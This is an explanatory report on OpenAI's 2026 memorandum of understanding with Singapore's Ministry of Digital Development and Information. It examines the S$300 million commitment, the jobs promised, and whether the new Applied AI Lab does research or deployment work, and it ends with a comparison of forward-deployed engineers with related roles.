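# OpenAI's Applied AI Lab in Singapore

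## What OpenAI and Singapore agreed in May 2026

OpenAI for Singapore is a partnership between OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). On 20 May 2026, the two signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a statement of intent that is usually not legally binding. OpenAI committed more than S$300 million (about US$234 million, according to MLex's *OpenAI to open first international applied AI lab in Singapore*, 2026). It also said it would open an Applied AI Lab in Singapore, its first outside the United States, with more than 200 technical roles "in the next few years".

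The signing took place at the ATxSummit, a two-day technology conference at the Capella hotel on Sentosa island. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the conference, according to BritCham Singapore's *Work on sector-wide AI projects has begun, starting with aviation sector*. OpenAI (2026) dated its announcement 19 May, using the US date.

A photograph in The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* shows four people at the signing. Josephine Teo, the minister, and Chng Kai Fong, the ministry's permanent secretary (a senior civil servant), represented Singapore. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, and Sandy Kunvatanagarn, its head of public policy for Southeast Asia, represented the company.

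In MDDI's press release, *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), Chng said the government wanted to develop Singapore's AI capabilities, get more enterprises using AI and secure "good jobs for Singaporeans". Dresser's stated aims were to help more organisations "put frontier AI to work", develop local talent and widen access. Neither mentioned sales, but Dresser's job is to bring in revenue, and an organisation that builds a system on OpenAI's models with the lab's help will probably keep paying for those models.

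MDDI called the MOU the government's first with OpenAI "to advance applied AI innovation, build AI talent, and make AI accessible". That claim is limited to MOUs with those aims. The Singapore Tourism Board, a state agency, has its own MOU with OpenAI, which it announced in *STB and OpenAI Sign First-of-its-kind MOU to Prepare Tourism Sector*.

The agreement was one of several AI announcements that day. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) lists it beside an expanded partnership with Google, a new research lab from the chip designer NVIDIA and a plan by Temus, a Singapore consultancy, to hire 50 AI professionals. Teo (2026), in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, welcomed NVIDIA's lab but did not mention OpenAI. For the ministry, the deal was part of a larger effort to draw AI companies to Singapore.

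### The two parties

OpenAI develops AI models and sells access to them. People and businesses subscribe to ChatGPT and to tools such as Codex, the company's coding agent, while software companies pay according to how much their programs use the models. Cher (2026) reports in *OpenAI grapples with surging startup demand in Apac* that the company offers startups technical support as well as credits and subscriptions. At the Singapore lab, OpenAI will go much further and supply engineers along with the software.

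Both sides repeatedly used the phrase "frontier AI", which refers to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at the time. The label is relative, so a model loses it as better ones appear. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model to carry out a multi-step task with little human supervision. An ordinary chatbot might explain how to check a batch of invoices for errors, while an agent would open the files, compare them with the accounts and draft the corrections.

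The priorities that MDDI presented in the annual parliamentary debate on ministries' spending include the AI skills of businesses and workers, online safety and digital government services, according to its *COS 2026* (2026). The ministry also drives AI Singapore, a national initiative for AI research and training, with IMDA and the National Research Foundation, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026). The press release names AI Singapore as one of the bodies with which OpenAI will work.

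### The three parts of the agreement

OpenAI and Singapore placed the Applied AI Lab at the centre of their partnership. Its staff will consist of technical specialists and forward-deployed engineers (FDEs), software engineers who work inside a customer's organisation to build a system for its particular problem.

The second part, "AI Talent for the Ecosystem", covers training and research partnerships with Singapore's education sector, and courses for people who already work in technology. The third, "AI for All", is for citizens who use public services, startup founders, and small business owners who might want a workshop.

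In principle, the parts support one another. The lab needs engineers, and the training should produce some of them. The organisations that the lab serves need staff who can run an AI system after the engineers leave, and small firms that will never work with an FDE can still adopt simpler tools. The boundaries between the parts are loose, however, as MDDI put a training course for future FDEs under the lab, while OpenAI put it under talent.

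The promises in the two announcements also differ, which matters to anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to them. MDDI listed accelerator programmes for startups among the partnership's initiatives, but OpenAI wrote only of "exploring" them. MDDI also included AI applications that would change how citizens deal with public services, but OpenAI did not mention these in its account of the third part. OpenAI listed tools for learning Mother Tongue languages, which MDDI left out.

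### Singapore's AI policy in 2026

The agreement fitted Singapore's National AI Strategy, whose current version, NAIS 2.0, dates from December 2023. In February 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong used his Budget speech, Singapore Budget's *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, to add the National AI Missions and the National AI Council to the strategy. He said Singapore's advantage "does not lie in building the largest frontier models" but in deploying AI effectively, responsibly and quickly. This reasoning helps explain a deal like the one with OpenAI, since a country that takes this view can get its most capable models from abroad and concentrate on learning to use them.

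The Missions are programmes to transform whole sectors with AI. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Harness AI as a Strategic Advantage* (2026), the government and industry first agree on a clear and ambitious problem in a sector. The government then aligns its research funding, regulation and efforts to attract investment so that companies can develop a solution, test it and use it at scale. The four sectors are advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare, and Teo said they together make up over 40 per cent of Singapore's economy.

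Work began first in aviation, which illustrates the kind of problem the government has in mind. Changi Airport's new terminal will add capacity for about 50 million passengers a year, but it won't enable more aircraft to land and take off. Teo said Singapore will need a new generation of air traffic management that allows more flights without reducing safety, and she presented this as one area where AI could help.

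The National AI Council is a committee of ministers that directs this work. It oversees the Missions, can commission new ones, and can "unlock regulations and resources" for AI projects. Wong, who is also finance minister, chairs it. The Ministry of Finance named six other members in February:

- Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister and minister for trade and industry
- Ong Ye Kung, minister for health
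- Josephine Teo, minister for digital development and information
- Tan See Leng, minister for manpower, who also handles energy and science in the trade ministry
- Chee Hong Tat, who heads the national development ministry and is also deputy chairman of the country's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS)
- Jeffrey Siow, acting minister for transport

Every Mission sector thus has a Council member directly responsible for it. This gives the Missions more political weight than a ministry's ordinary programmes, and helps explain why a company would want its lab mentioned alongside the Missions.

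Broader schemes for ordinary firms and workers run alongside the Missions. The largest, the National AI Impact Programme, aims to support 10,000 enterprises and 100,000 workers over three years. OpenAI said it would take part in this programme, so the talent part of the agreement connects to an existing scheme. The lab is the only part of the agreement explicitly tied to the Missions.

### The lab's four fields and the four Missions

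MDDI said that the lab would support work in line with "Singapore's AI Missions and national priorities", particularly in public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure. Only two of these four fields are also among the four AI Missions.

| Area | Field named for the lab | National AI Mission | Place in the May 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Mission |
| Healthcare | Yes | Yes | Mission |
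| Public services | Yes | No | Separate priority for government |
| Digital infrastructure | Yes | No | Nearest match is the priority for computing capacity |
| Advanced manufacturing | No | Yes | Mission |
| Connectivity | No | Yes | Mission |

The last column follows the update to the national strategy that the Singapore government published on the day of the signing. In the strategy, "connectivity" means air, sea and land transport rather than broadband. Data centres come under a separate priority for computing capacity. Public services are also outside the Missions. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026), a summary of the same document, lists the Missions and the use of AI across government as separate efforts.

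MDDI's phrase "and national priorities" covers the areas that have no AI Mission. OpenAI shortened it to "AI Mission priorities", and The Straits Times wrote that the lab would advance AI missions in public services and digital infrastructure, although no such Missions exist.

Neither side explained the choice of fields, but a possible reason is the kind of work involved. Teo described manufacturing in terms of robots and simulated factories, and her transport examples included moving baggage between terminals and sequencing aircraft on runways. Such projects depend heavily on machinery and specialised control systems. Much of the work in banks, hospitals and government offices consists of reading, writing and answering questions, which suits the models that OpenAI sells. OpenAI had also already worked with two government bodies, ServiceSG and GovTech, on Chat.Gov.SG, a chatbot that directs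 citizens to the right scheme or agency. Because MDDI wrote "particularly", the lab can still take on projects for a factory or a port.

Even where the lists match, the link to the Missions was weak in May because the government had published little more than an outline of them. For finance, the strategy update mentioned fighting financial crime, tools for managing money and new kinds of cross-border payment. When OpenAI agreed to support work in line with the Missions, it could not yet have known in any detail what that work would be in finance. On 18 November 2026 Gan, who chairs MAS, set out initiatives for the finance Missions at the Singapore FinTech Festival (MAS, 2026). *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (Low, 2026) gives their subjects as preventing financial crime, improving access to financing, and safe "agentic transactions", meaning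 those that AI agents carry out.

### Points that the announcement left open

The money is the least clear of the terms. MDDI described it as a commitment by OpenAI to strengthen Singapore's "AI ecosystem". Philbert Gomez, who heads Digital Industry Singapore, a joint office of three government agencies, called it an "investment". Neither announcement breaks the sum down into salaries, offices, training and free use of OpenAI's products, and The Straits Times noted that the commitment had no timeframe. Still, the agreement includes a figure, unlike at least one later deal of the same kind. OpenAI for Chile is non-binding and sets no investment, as Constantin (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*.

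The purpose of the lab is also uncertain. The word "lab" suggests research, but almost everything MDDI and OpenAI wrote about it in May concerns engineers who help organisations use existing models. Members of the government have since described it in different ways. Tan (2026), in *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure*, told Parliament in September that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, had both "set up research labs in Singapore".

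Chng spoke of good jobs for Singaporeans, but OpenAI promised "Singapore-based technical roles", which need not go to Singaporeans. Neither side said what share would go to citizens. It is also unclear whether the total includes existing staff. MDDI wrote of expanding a team "to more than 200 roles", which would count the people OpenAI already employed in such work in Singapore, whereas OpenAI wrote that it would "create" more than 200.

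## What the S$300 million commitment means

In announcements like this one, a commitment is a company's promise to spend a certain amount. OpenAI made the promise, so the money should come from OpenAI. Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), which attracts investment to the country, uses the word in the same way. It counts the "investment commitments" it secures each year and expects companies to carry out the latest ones over the next five years (EDB, 2026).

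Readers can easily mistake a commitment for one of several other arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens | How it compares with the S$300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Investment already made | A company has spent money on staff, offices or equipment | Neither side said in May how much OpenAI had spent, if anything |
| Grant | A funder gives money for a stated purpose and does not expect it back | Some of the money could take this form, but neither side said so |
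| Contract | Each side owes the other something definite, and a court can award compensation if one fails to deliver | The two sides signed an MOU, which usually has no such force |
| Government purchase | A government pays a company for goods or services | The promised money comes from the company |

An example of a government purchase is the S$250,000 of software services that Singapore bought over five years from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The minister Indranee Rajah gave Parliament this figure in April 2026, and the Workers' Party, Singapore's main opposition party, published her reply in *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026).

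The government may well buy from OpenAI too. The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* describes the government as the lab's "most significant single customer and partner", but neither MDDI nor OpenAI mentioned a purchase in May. If ministries pay for the lab's work or for OpenAI's models, the company's net contribution to Singapore will be smaller than the headline figure.

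### How far the MOU binds OpenAI

Singapore's contract law comes from English common law. For a contract to exist, the parties must agree on reasonably certain terms, each must give something of value, and they must intend the agreement to be legally binding. A court could treat an MOU as a contract if its wording met these conditions, whatever the document's title. Most MOUs rule this out with a clause stating that the parties don't intend to be bound.

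That clause often has exceptions. The parties may agree to be bound on confidentiality, the use of each other's names and logos, or which country's law applies. The rest of a typical MOU describes what they hope to do together, and they sign separate contracts later for particular projects. For example, a hospital that wanted OpenAI's engineers to build it a system would normally need its own contract covering the price, the handling of patient data and responsibility for errors.

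MDDI and OpenAI summarised the MOU in their announcements but did not include its text. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the announcements whether any part is binding, when the agreement expires, how OpenAI must report its progress or whether the MOU contains the S$300 million figure. MDDI wrote that the partnership "represents" a commitment of that size, which could refer to a promise that OpenAI made outside the document.

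Even if the commitment were binding, it would be hard to enforce as announced, because it sets no deadline and doesn't define what counts towards the total. If OpenAI had spent S$100 million by 2031, it could say that the rest was still to come, or that it had spent more than its critics thought.

OpenAI has other reasons to keep its word. It wants to sell to Singapore's banks, hospitals and public agencies, and a government that felt let down could turn to a competitor. This pressure works best on promises that outsiders can check. Outsiders could probably find out whether the lab had opened, but they would need OpenAI's accounts to find out how much it had spent.

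### What the sum covers

According to OpenAI's announcement, the commitment backs the whole partnership, of which the lab is only one part. Many headlines nevertheless linked the money to the lab alone. The full headline of The Online Citizen's *OpenAI commits over S$300 million to Singapore* (2026) ends with "for first overseas Applied AI Lab", although the article describes the money as support for Singapore's AI ecosystem. The Next Web's headline also pairs the lab with the full amount.

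The S$300 million also pays for teacher hackathons, courses for software engineers, help for startups and workshops for small businesses, so not all of it is available to the lab. These programs probably cost much less than employing 200 engineers, but neither side published a budget for any of them.

The timing is equally unclear. OpenAI and MDDI both gave "the next few years" as the timeframe for the 200 roles, not the money. Spending S$300 million over three years would come to S$100 million a year. Spread over ten years, it would be S$30 million a year, which would pay for a much smaller programme.

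The Next Web also pointed out that OpenAI had not divided the sum between running costs, such as wages and rent, and capital spending on things that last for years, such as buildings and machinery. The difference matters to Singapore because a company can cut wages within months but can't easily take a building with it when it leaves. Most of the lab's spending will probably be running costs, since software engineers need little more than computers and desks. OpenAI said it expected to take more office space as the team grew, but it didn't mention building anything.

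Some of the commitment may not be cash. MDDI's list of promises includes access to Codex for people in a training scheme, online learning materials and sessions led by OpenAI's experts. If OpenAI counts free access to Codex at the price it charges customers, the contribution will look larger than its cost to the company. Many technology companies value donated software this way, and neither side said how OpenAI would value the access.

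It is also unclear how much of the spending is new. OpenAI opened a regional office in Singapore in 2024, as The Next Web noted, and was already paying for staff and rent there. If those costs count towards the S$300 million, OpenAI would have spent part of it anyway. Outsiders also don't know whether Singapore spending by the OpenAI Deployment Company, its majority-owned business that also places engineers with customers, would count. OpenAI launched that company in the same month but did not mention it in the Singapore announcement.

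OpenAI committed "more than" S$300 million, so the figure is a minimum, though some reports left out the words "more than".

### The sum in US dollars

S$300 million is about US$234 million at the May 2026 exchange rate of about S$1.28 to the US dollar. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) used the same rate in November, converting US$10 billion to S$12.8 billion, so the conversion still holds.

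The Business Times reported in July, in the line under Cher's headline, that OpenAI would commit "more than US$300 million", about S$384 million, or 28 per cent more than the company had announced. Someone probably wrote the wrong currency, since both MDDI and OpenAI gave the figure in Singapore dollars and the line repeats the number 300 alongside the 200 roles from the May announcement. The line also applies "in the next few years" to both the money and the roles, which gives the impression that OpenAI had set a rough deadline for its spending.

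The commitment is in Singapore dollars, so its cost in US dollars depends on the exchange rate. If the Singapore dollar rose to S$1.20 per US dollar, OpenAI would need US$250 million to meet it.

### How the money relates to the jobs

The calculation below shows whether S$300 million is a plausible sum for a team of 200. It uses the role-year, which is one job filled for one year. The figures are illustrative and do not describe OpenAI's plans. They assume that OpenAI spends exactly S$300 million, all on 200 roles.

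| Assumed staffing | Role-years | Money per role-year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 roles filled throughout five years | 1,000 | S$300,000 (US$234,000) |
| Even growth from 0 to 200 over three years, then 200 for two more | 700 | About S$429,000 (US$335,000) |
| Even growth from 0 to 200 over five years | 500 | S$600,000 (US$469,000) |
| Even growth from 0 to 200 over three years, with no later spending counted | 300 | S$1 million (US$781,000) |

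A team that grows evenly from 0 to 200 has 100 members on average. Over five years, that makes 500 role-years, half as many as if all 200 had started on the first day. The same money therefore provides twice as much per role-year.

The figures range from S$300,000 to S$1 million, although the total and the final team size are the same in every row. Only the pace of hiring and the period differ, and OpenAI has disclosed neither. Dividing S$300 million by 200 gives S$1.5 million per job, but this figure means little without a number of years.

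These amounts are not salaries, because an employer also pays for office space, equipment, travel, recruitment and, for Singapore citizens and permanent residents, compulsory contributions to their savings accounts. AI companies often give employees shares too, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it would count these towards the commitment.

A comparison with FDE pay can therefore test only whether the sum is large enough. If each role cost OpenAI S$400,000 a year in total and the team grew evenly to 200 people over five years, it would cost S$200 million, leaving S$100 million for training, workshops and everything else. If all 200 people started at once, at the same cost per role, the team would cost S$400 million, and OpenAI would have to spend more than its minimum or keep the roles for less time. The comparison can't show which of these OpenAI intends, and San Francisco salaries would be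 a poor guide to costs in Singapore.

As a rough local comparison, EDB expects about two-thirds of the jobs from the 2025 investment commitments to pay more than S$5,000 a month before deductions, or S$60,000 a year. Even the lowest amount in the table is five times that. S$300 million could pay for 200 jobs that are well paid by Singapore's standards for several years, so the two headline numbers are at least compatible.

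### Whether Singapore offered anything in return

Governments often pay part of the cost of the investments they announce, through grants or tax incentives. Neither MDDI nor OpenAI mentioned either kind of support in May, and no later disclosure is known.

OpenAI may still have received government incentives. Digital Industry Singapore, whose head welcomed the deal in OpenAI's announcement, is partly an office of EDB. EDB describes access to government incentives as one of its services to investors, and the service is meant to attract companies like OpenAI.

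Gan Kim Yong, the trade minister, described the general policy on incentives six weeks before the signing. The MP Jamus Lim had asked what foreign companies must do for Singaporean workers in return for tax incentives. In his reply, which the Workers' Party published, Gan said the government offers incentives only if its agencies judge that the incentives are needed to secure an investment and that the company would bring a net benefit to the economy.

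Companies that receive tax incentives must meet targets, which can cover jobs, local employment, business spending or investment in fixed assets. The government adjusts the targets to each project. It can withdraw the incentives and recover benefits from companies that fall short, though Gan said the "vast majority" had met their commitments. Lim had also asked how many companies had lost incentives over five years and how much money the government had recovered, but Gan gave neither number.

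If OpenAI did receive a tax incentive, the commitment would cost it less than S$300 million, because taxpayers would bear part of the cost. Singapore could also hold the company to its commitments more firmly than an MOU normally allows, because the incentive would come with specific targets and a penalty for missing them. Those targets might be the most enforceable promises in the deal, though neither side has mentioned a document that sets them out.

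### How large the commitment is

The S$300 million (US$234 million) commitment is small for OpenAI. The company's revenue reached US$10 billion in the three months to September 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts annualised revenue at about US$50 billion by the end of November. Annualised revenue is an estimate that projects a short period's sales over a full year. At that rate, OpenAI takes in the full amount of the commitment in less than two days.

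Some reports from September put OpenAI's annualised revenue at US$70 billion, which would make the commitment look even smaller. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure came from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Anthropic records the full price as revenue when a customer buys its AI through a cloud company, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners. The US$50 billion figure follows OpenAI's usual method.

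OpenAI expects to spend US$45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to a report by The Information that Forlini cites. Forlini also writes that revenue has barely grown in two months and that the company is struggling to complete a funding round. Yet a source familiar with its finances told Fortune that it had US$130 billion on its balance sheet. OpenAI can therefore easily afford the Singapore commitment, and if it fails to deliver, the reason is more likely to be a change of priorities than a lack of money. If it is under pressure to cut costs, it might well start with spending that no contract requires.

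OpenAI's commitment is roughly three-tenths of the amount that Singapore's government has committed to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, which is over S$1 billion. The public money pays for research and the training of researchers, while most of OpenAI's promises concern the use of existing models. The MP He Ting Ru cited the government's figure in a parliamentary question that asked how the money would be divided between basic research, applied research and talent. MDDI (2026) replied that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations". OpenAI's commitment also lacks a detailed public breakdown.

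The Next Web gives a much higher figure for Singapore's public-sector AI commitments since 2024, at more than $7 billion. It provides no source or breakdown, so the number is a poor basis for comparison.

EDB's annual figures are the closest match, because they also record what companies have promised. The agency uses two main measures. EDB defines fixed asset investment as a company's additional capital spending on facilities, equipment and machinery. Total business expenditure is the additional amount a company will spend each year on running costs such as wages and rent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore netted bigger haul of $14.2b in investments in 2025*.

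In 2025, the latest full year, companies committed S$14.2 billion in fixed assets and S$8.9 billion a year in business expenditure. If OpenAI spent its whole S$300 million on fixed assets, that would equal about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. Business expenditure is a better measure for a team of engineers. Spread over five years, the commitment comes to S$60 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of the 2025 figure.

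The 200 roles are about 1.3 per cent of the 15,700 jobs that EDB expects from the 2025 commitments, so the deal is a modest addition to what Singapore attracts every year. Manufacturing projects, many of them in semiconductors, accounted for S$12.1 billion of the fixed assets. The lab is also one of many recent AI projects, as Digital Industry Singapore has secured more than 60 corporate AI centres since 2024.

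The jobs may matter more to the government than these percentages suggest. The jobs EDB expected from new commitments fell from 18,700 in 2024 to 15,700 in 2025, even though promised spending rose, and the agency warned that job creation would become harder.

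## Whether the lab does research or deployment

The name "Applied AI Lab" doesn't make clear whether the staff in Singapore will do research or deployment, because AI companies use "lab" for very different kinds of teams. A research team would make Singapore a place where people invent AI methods, while a deployment team could make local banks and hospitals more productive using methods invented elsewhere.

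### Three kinds of unit

A research lab produces new models, new methods or published findings. An applied research lab develops new techniques for a particular use, such as medicine or translation. A deployment team adapts existing models to a customer's work.

Suppose a hospital wants AI to draft the summaries that patients take home. A deployment team would connect an existing model to the hospital's records, write its instructions and test the drafts with doctors. Applied researchers might invent a way to catch statements in a draft that the records don't support, and show that the method also works in other hospitals. A research lab might train a new model that makes fewer such mistakes in any kind of document.

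Research and deployment overlap, since a deployment engineer who can't get a model to work reliably may have to invent a new method. A reasonable test for research is whether the result is new and useful to more than one customer. A new method that others can reuse, with evidence that it works, is applied research, while software that only one hospital can use is deployment, even if it was hard to write.

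### How OpenAI and MDDI described the work

The May announcements point to deployment. OpenAI wrote that "in practice" the lab meant new technical jobs and a global hub for FDEs. MDDI wrote that the staff would help Singaporean partners turn frontier AI into "everyday economic capability". Neither mentioned training models, publishing papers or hiring research scientists for the lab. The only course MDDI listed under the lab, a bootcamp for mid-career software engineers, is about building "real-world AI systems".

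The Next Web concluded in May that OpenAI was opening a "deployment-and-partnerships unit", not a frontier research lab. eWeek's *OpenAI Bets S$300M on Singapore as Its Asian Applied AI Hub* (2026) likewise describes a lab that will tailor existing models instead of creating new ones. Both outlets seem to have worked mainly from the announcements, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. OpenAI's August newsletter is more useful because it describes the 200 jobs as "applied technology and technical-success roles". "Technical Success" is the company's label for teams that help customers use its products.

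The MOU places research partnerships under talent, not under the lab. The August newsletter announced one with the National University of Singapore (NUS). OpenAI said it would "explore" joint research on how AI develops and how people can apply it responsibly. It didn't name a project or budget, or link the research to the lab.

OpenAI also funds some research in Singapore by outside researchers. *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes a team at Nanyang Technological University that is using spending data from 1.5 million South Koreans to build a system that predicts how people will respond to government policies such as cash handouts. The team won the grant in a worldwide call for projects, so the grant is weak evidence about the lab.

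A later agreement in Poland shows that OpenAI is willing to make research central to a partnership abroad. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in October to work with NASK on testing advanced AI systems, finding their weaknesses and strengthening safeguards. If OpenAI had planned similar work for the Singapore lab, it would probably have said so in May, when both sides wanted the partnership to sound impressive.

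### The trade ministry's "research labs"

The main evidence that the lab does research is Tan's statement to Parliament on 9 September that the two companies had set up "research labs" to "anchor substantive research and engineering work here". A minister may know about plans that a company hasn't published, so the statement deserves some weight.

However, it was one sentence in a long answer about AI and the economy, and Tan named no researcher, project or result. One of the MPs had asked how much value Singapore was capturing through local research and intellectual property, and a research lab would have been a stronger answer to that question than a deployment team.

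Tan may also have grouped two different units under one label. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, gave both companies' units the opposite label, "applied AI labs".

Alternatively, Tan may have used "research" in a broad sense. The OECD, whose definitions many governments use for their statistics, counts "experimental development" as part of research and development. The term covers using existing knowledge to create new products or processes, as long as the work is novel and its outcome uncertain. Routine installation would not meet that standard, but some of the harder FDE projects could, so Tan's statement could be partly right even if the lab never employs a research scientist.

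### OpenAI's job advertisements in Singapore

Four of OpenAI's job advertisements for Singapore describe customer work. Job advertisements are better evidence of what a lab does than its label, because a company has to tell applicants what the work involves.

The team in OpenAI's *Applied AI Engineer, Cyber* job listing helps customers choose uses for AI, design a system and take it from prototype to lasting use. OpenAI's *AI Support Engineer* is a customer-support job for people who can resolve complex technical problems. OpenAI listed its *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering* job, which has since closed, under a department called "Model Deployment for Business".

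The fourth, OpenAI's *AI Deployment Engineer, Startups*, comes closest to applied research. The team advises young companies and works with OpenAI's researchers to turn what it learns into "evaluation systems, product improvements, and better model behavior". Evaluation systems are tests that measure how well a model does a task. If engineers in Singapore found that a model often misread a certain kind of contract, they could write tests for that fault, and researchers could use them to improve the next model.

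This kind of feedback is valuable to OpenAI, but the resulting research could happen in San Francisco or London. The Singapore lab would then supply the problems and some of the tests, while people elsewhere developed the new methods. Four advertisements are only a sample of OpenAI's hiring, so they don't rule out research posts in Singapore.

### What Singapore is first in

OpenAI called the lab its first "outside the United States", but it is not OpenAI's first research site abroad. Almost three years earlier, in June 2023, OpenAI announced its first international office, in London, and planned from the start to have a research team there, along with engineering and sales (OpenAI, 2023).

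In February 2026 OpenAI said it would make London its largest research hub outside San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). It had about 30 researchers there, and the London team had contributed to Codex and GPT-5.2. ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* adds that staff at the hub would "own key components" of the company's research on frontier models. OpenAI has made no comparable promise about Singapore. "Largest" suggests that OpenAI has or expects other research sites, but London alone rules out the broad reading of "first".

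London also shows that an office's size is a poor guide to its work. By April OpenAI employed about 200 people there, in research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. It promised about the same number of roles for the Singapore lab. If London still had about 30 researchers, they made up 15 per cent of the staff at OpenAI's main overseas research site. A small research group in a mostly commercial office can therefore do important work, and Singapore could one day have such a group without changing the lab's overall character.

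Singapore was the first place outside the United States where OpenAI announced a unit called an Applied AI Lab, but it was the only one for less than five months. On 12 October 2026 OpenAI announced another at its EU headquarters in Dublin, as part of an expansion that would add 200 jobs in Ireland. *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, Applied AI Lab, in Dublin* (Kitson, 2026) says the lab's technical staff will include forward-deployed engineers, solutions engineers and privacy engineers. The 200 jobs also cover sales and customer support, so the lab will account for only some of them.

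In its announcements for Dublin and Singapore, OpenAI used "Applied AI Lab" for a group of engineers who work with customers, and it didn't list research scientists among the staff in either city. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, also calls the Irish lab a deployment unit. She counts Singapore's lab as the first and Dublin's as the second, which excludes an American one. The phrase "first outside the United States" implies that an American lab exists, but OpenAI didn't identify it in the May announcement. It may have meant its San Francisco teams that do similar work under another name.

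### Google DeepMind's lab in Singapore

Google DeepMind, the other company in Tan's sentence, announced its Singapore lab in November 2025, six months before OpenAI announced its own. In *We're expanding our presence in Singapore to advance AI*, Ibrahim (2025) calls it a research lab and lists research scientists first among its staff, then software engineers and "AI impact experts". Its tasks include improving the core capabilities of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and studying the languages and cultures of Asia and the Pacific.

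Yi Tay, a DeepMind researcher who lives in Singapore and helped found the team, wrote in *2025 introspections* (Tay, 2025) that he expected the team to become "the first ever frontier lab in Singapore". According to the AI podcast Latent Space, the team was looking for researchers in reasoning and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

On his website, Tay says he leads the Singapore Gemini team and works on post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of data. He also says that in 2026 he co-invented a method that Google now uses widely in its latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. This is his own account, but it is specific, and OpenAI has announced no similar work from Singapore.

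Tay's case also shows that it can be hard to say where research happens, because a researcher who lives in Singapore may work on a project run from another continent. He wrote that he worked nights with colleagues in California, New York and sometimes London, and that he didn't identify with Singapore's local research community. OpenAI could have researchers in Singapore who work the same way, and they might have nothing to do with the Applied AI Lab.

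DeepMind's lab does applied work too. Its tasks, according to Ibrahim, include putting the latest models into Google products and serving the company's cloud customers. Google DeepMind's *Strengthening Singapore’s AI Future* (2026) describes a running assistant for blind athletes, which the company is testing with a disability agency. It also describes research with IMDA and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests, on measuring the safety of models that work in several languages and with more than text. The two labs' practical projects overlap, but DeepMind has made research an explicit part of its lab's job.

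OpenAI's lab more closely resembles the Google Cloud Singapore Engineering Center, a separate unit that Google launched in September 2026. Its engineers and support teams help companies with technical problems, according to an EDB article. CNA's *AI talent in Singapore* (2026) puts its staff at more than 85 specialists. Google has placed these engineers alongside the DeepMind lab so that they can turn its research into systems for customers. OpenAI has announced customer-facing work in Singapore, but no equivalent of the DeepMind lab there.

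### Evidence that would show research

The evidence so far supports calling the lab a deployment team that may do some applied research. The table lists the evidence that would justify a stronger description.

| Kind of evidence | What would show research | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | OpenAI employs people at the lab whose main job is to develop new models or methods | FDEs consult researchers in other offices |
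| Papers | Lab staff publish a new method or finding, with results that others can check | OpenAI publishes a customer's success story |
| Model training | Lab staff design and direct the training of a new model | Engineers adjust an existing model for one customer by a standard method |
| Evaluation methods | Lab staff create a new kind of test that proves useful beyond one project | Engineers check that one bank's system works |

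For model training, where the people are matters more than where the computers are, since a team in Singapore could run a training job in an American data centre. The word "research" in an announcement is also weak evidence. The "new research" in OpenAI's NUS newsletter was a survey of 514 students that the polling company Pureprofile ran for OpenAI.

Papers from the lab would be strong evidence that it does research, but their absence would prove little, because AI companies keep much of their best work secret. Tay wrote that he had contributed to a basic change in the design of Gemini 3 and could say little about it publicly. Outsiders can more easily find research staff, through job advertisements and professional profiles.

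New evaluation methods are probably the most likely form of research at the lab, because its engineers can develop them through work they will do anyway. People in Singapore often mix English with Mandarin, Malay or Tamil in one conversation, so an engineer building a system for a clinic would need to know whether the model could follow them. If that engineer devised a new way to measure this and OpenAI's teams in other countries adopted it, the lab would have done applied research.

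## How forward-deployed engineers work

Forward-deployed engineers (FDEs) build systems for customers and take the lessons back to the company that makes the underlying product. Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, describes FDEs as alternating between the customer's team and their employer's product engineers.

The job overlaps with three older ones:

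| Role | Employer | Main work | After the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDE | The company that sells the technology | Builds a system with the customer's staff and gets it into use | Moves to another customer and passes lessons to the product team |
| Consultant | An advisory firm | Recommends changes and sometimes carries them out | Moves to another client, often with no product of their own to improve |
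| Sales engineer | The company that sells the technology | Shows customers what the product could do for them | Leaves most of the building to the customer |
| In-house developer | The customer | Builds and maintains the customer's software | Stays and keeps the system running |

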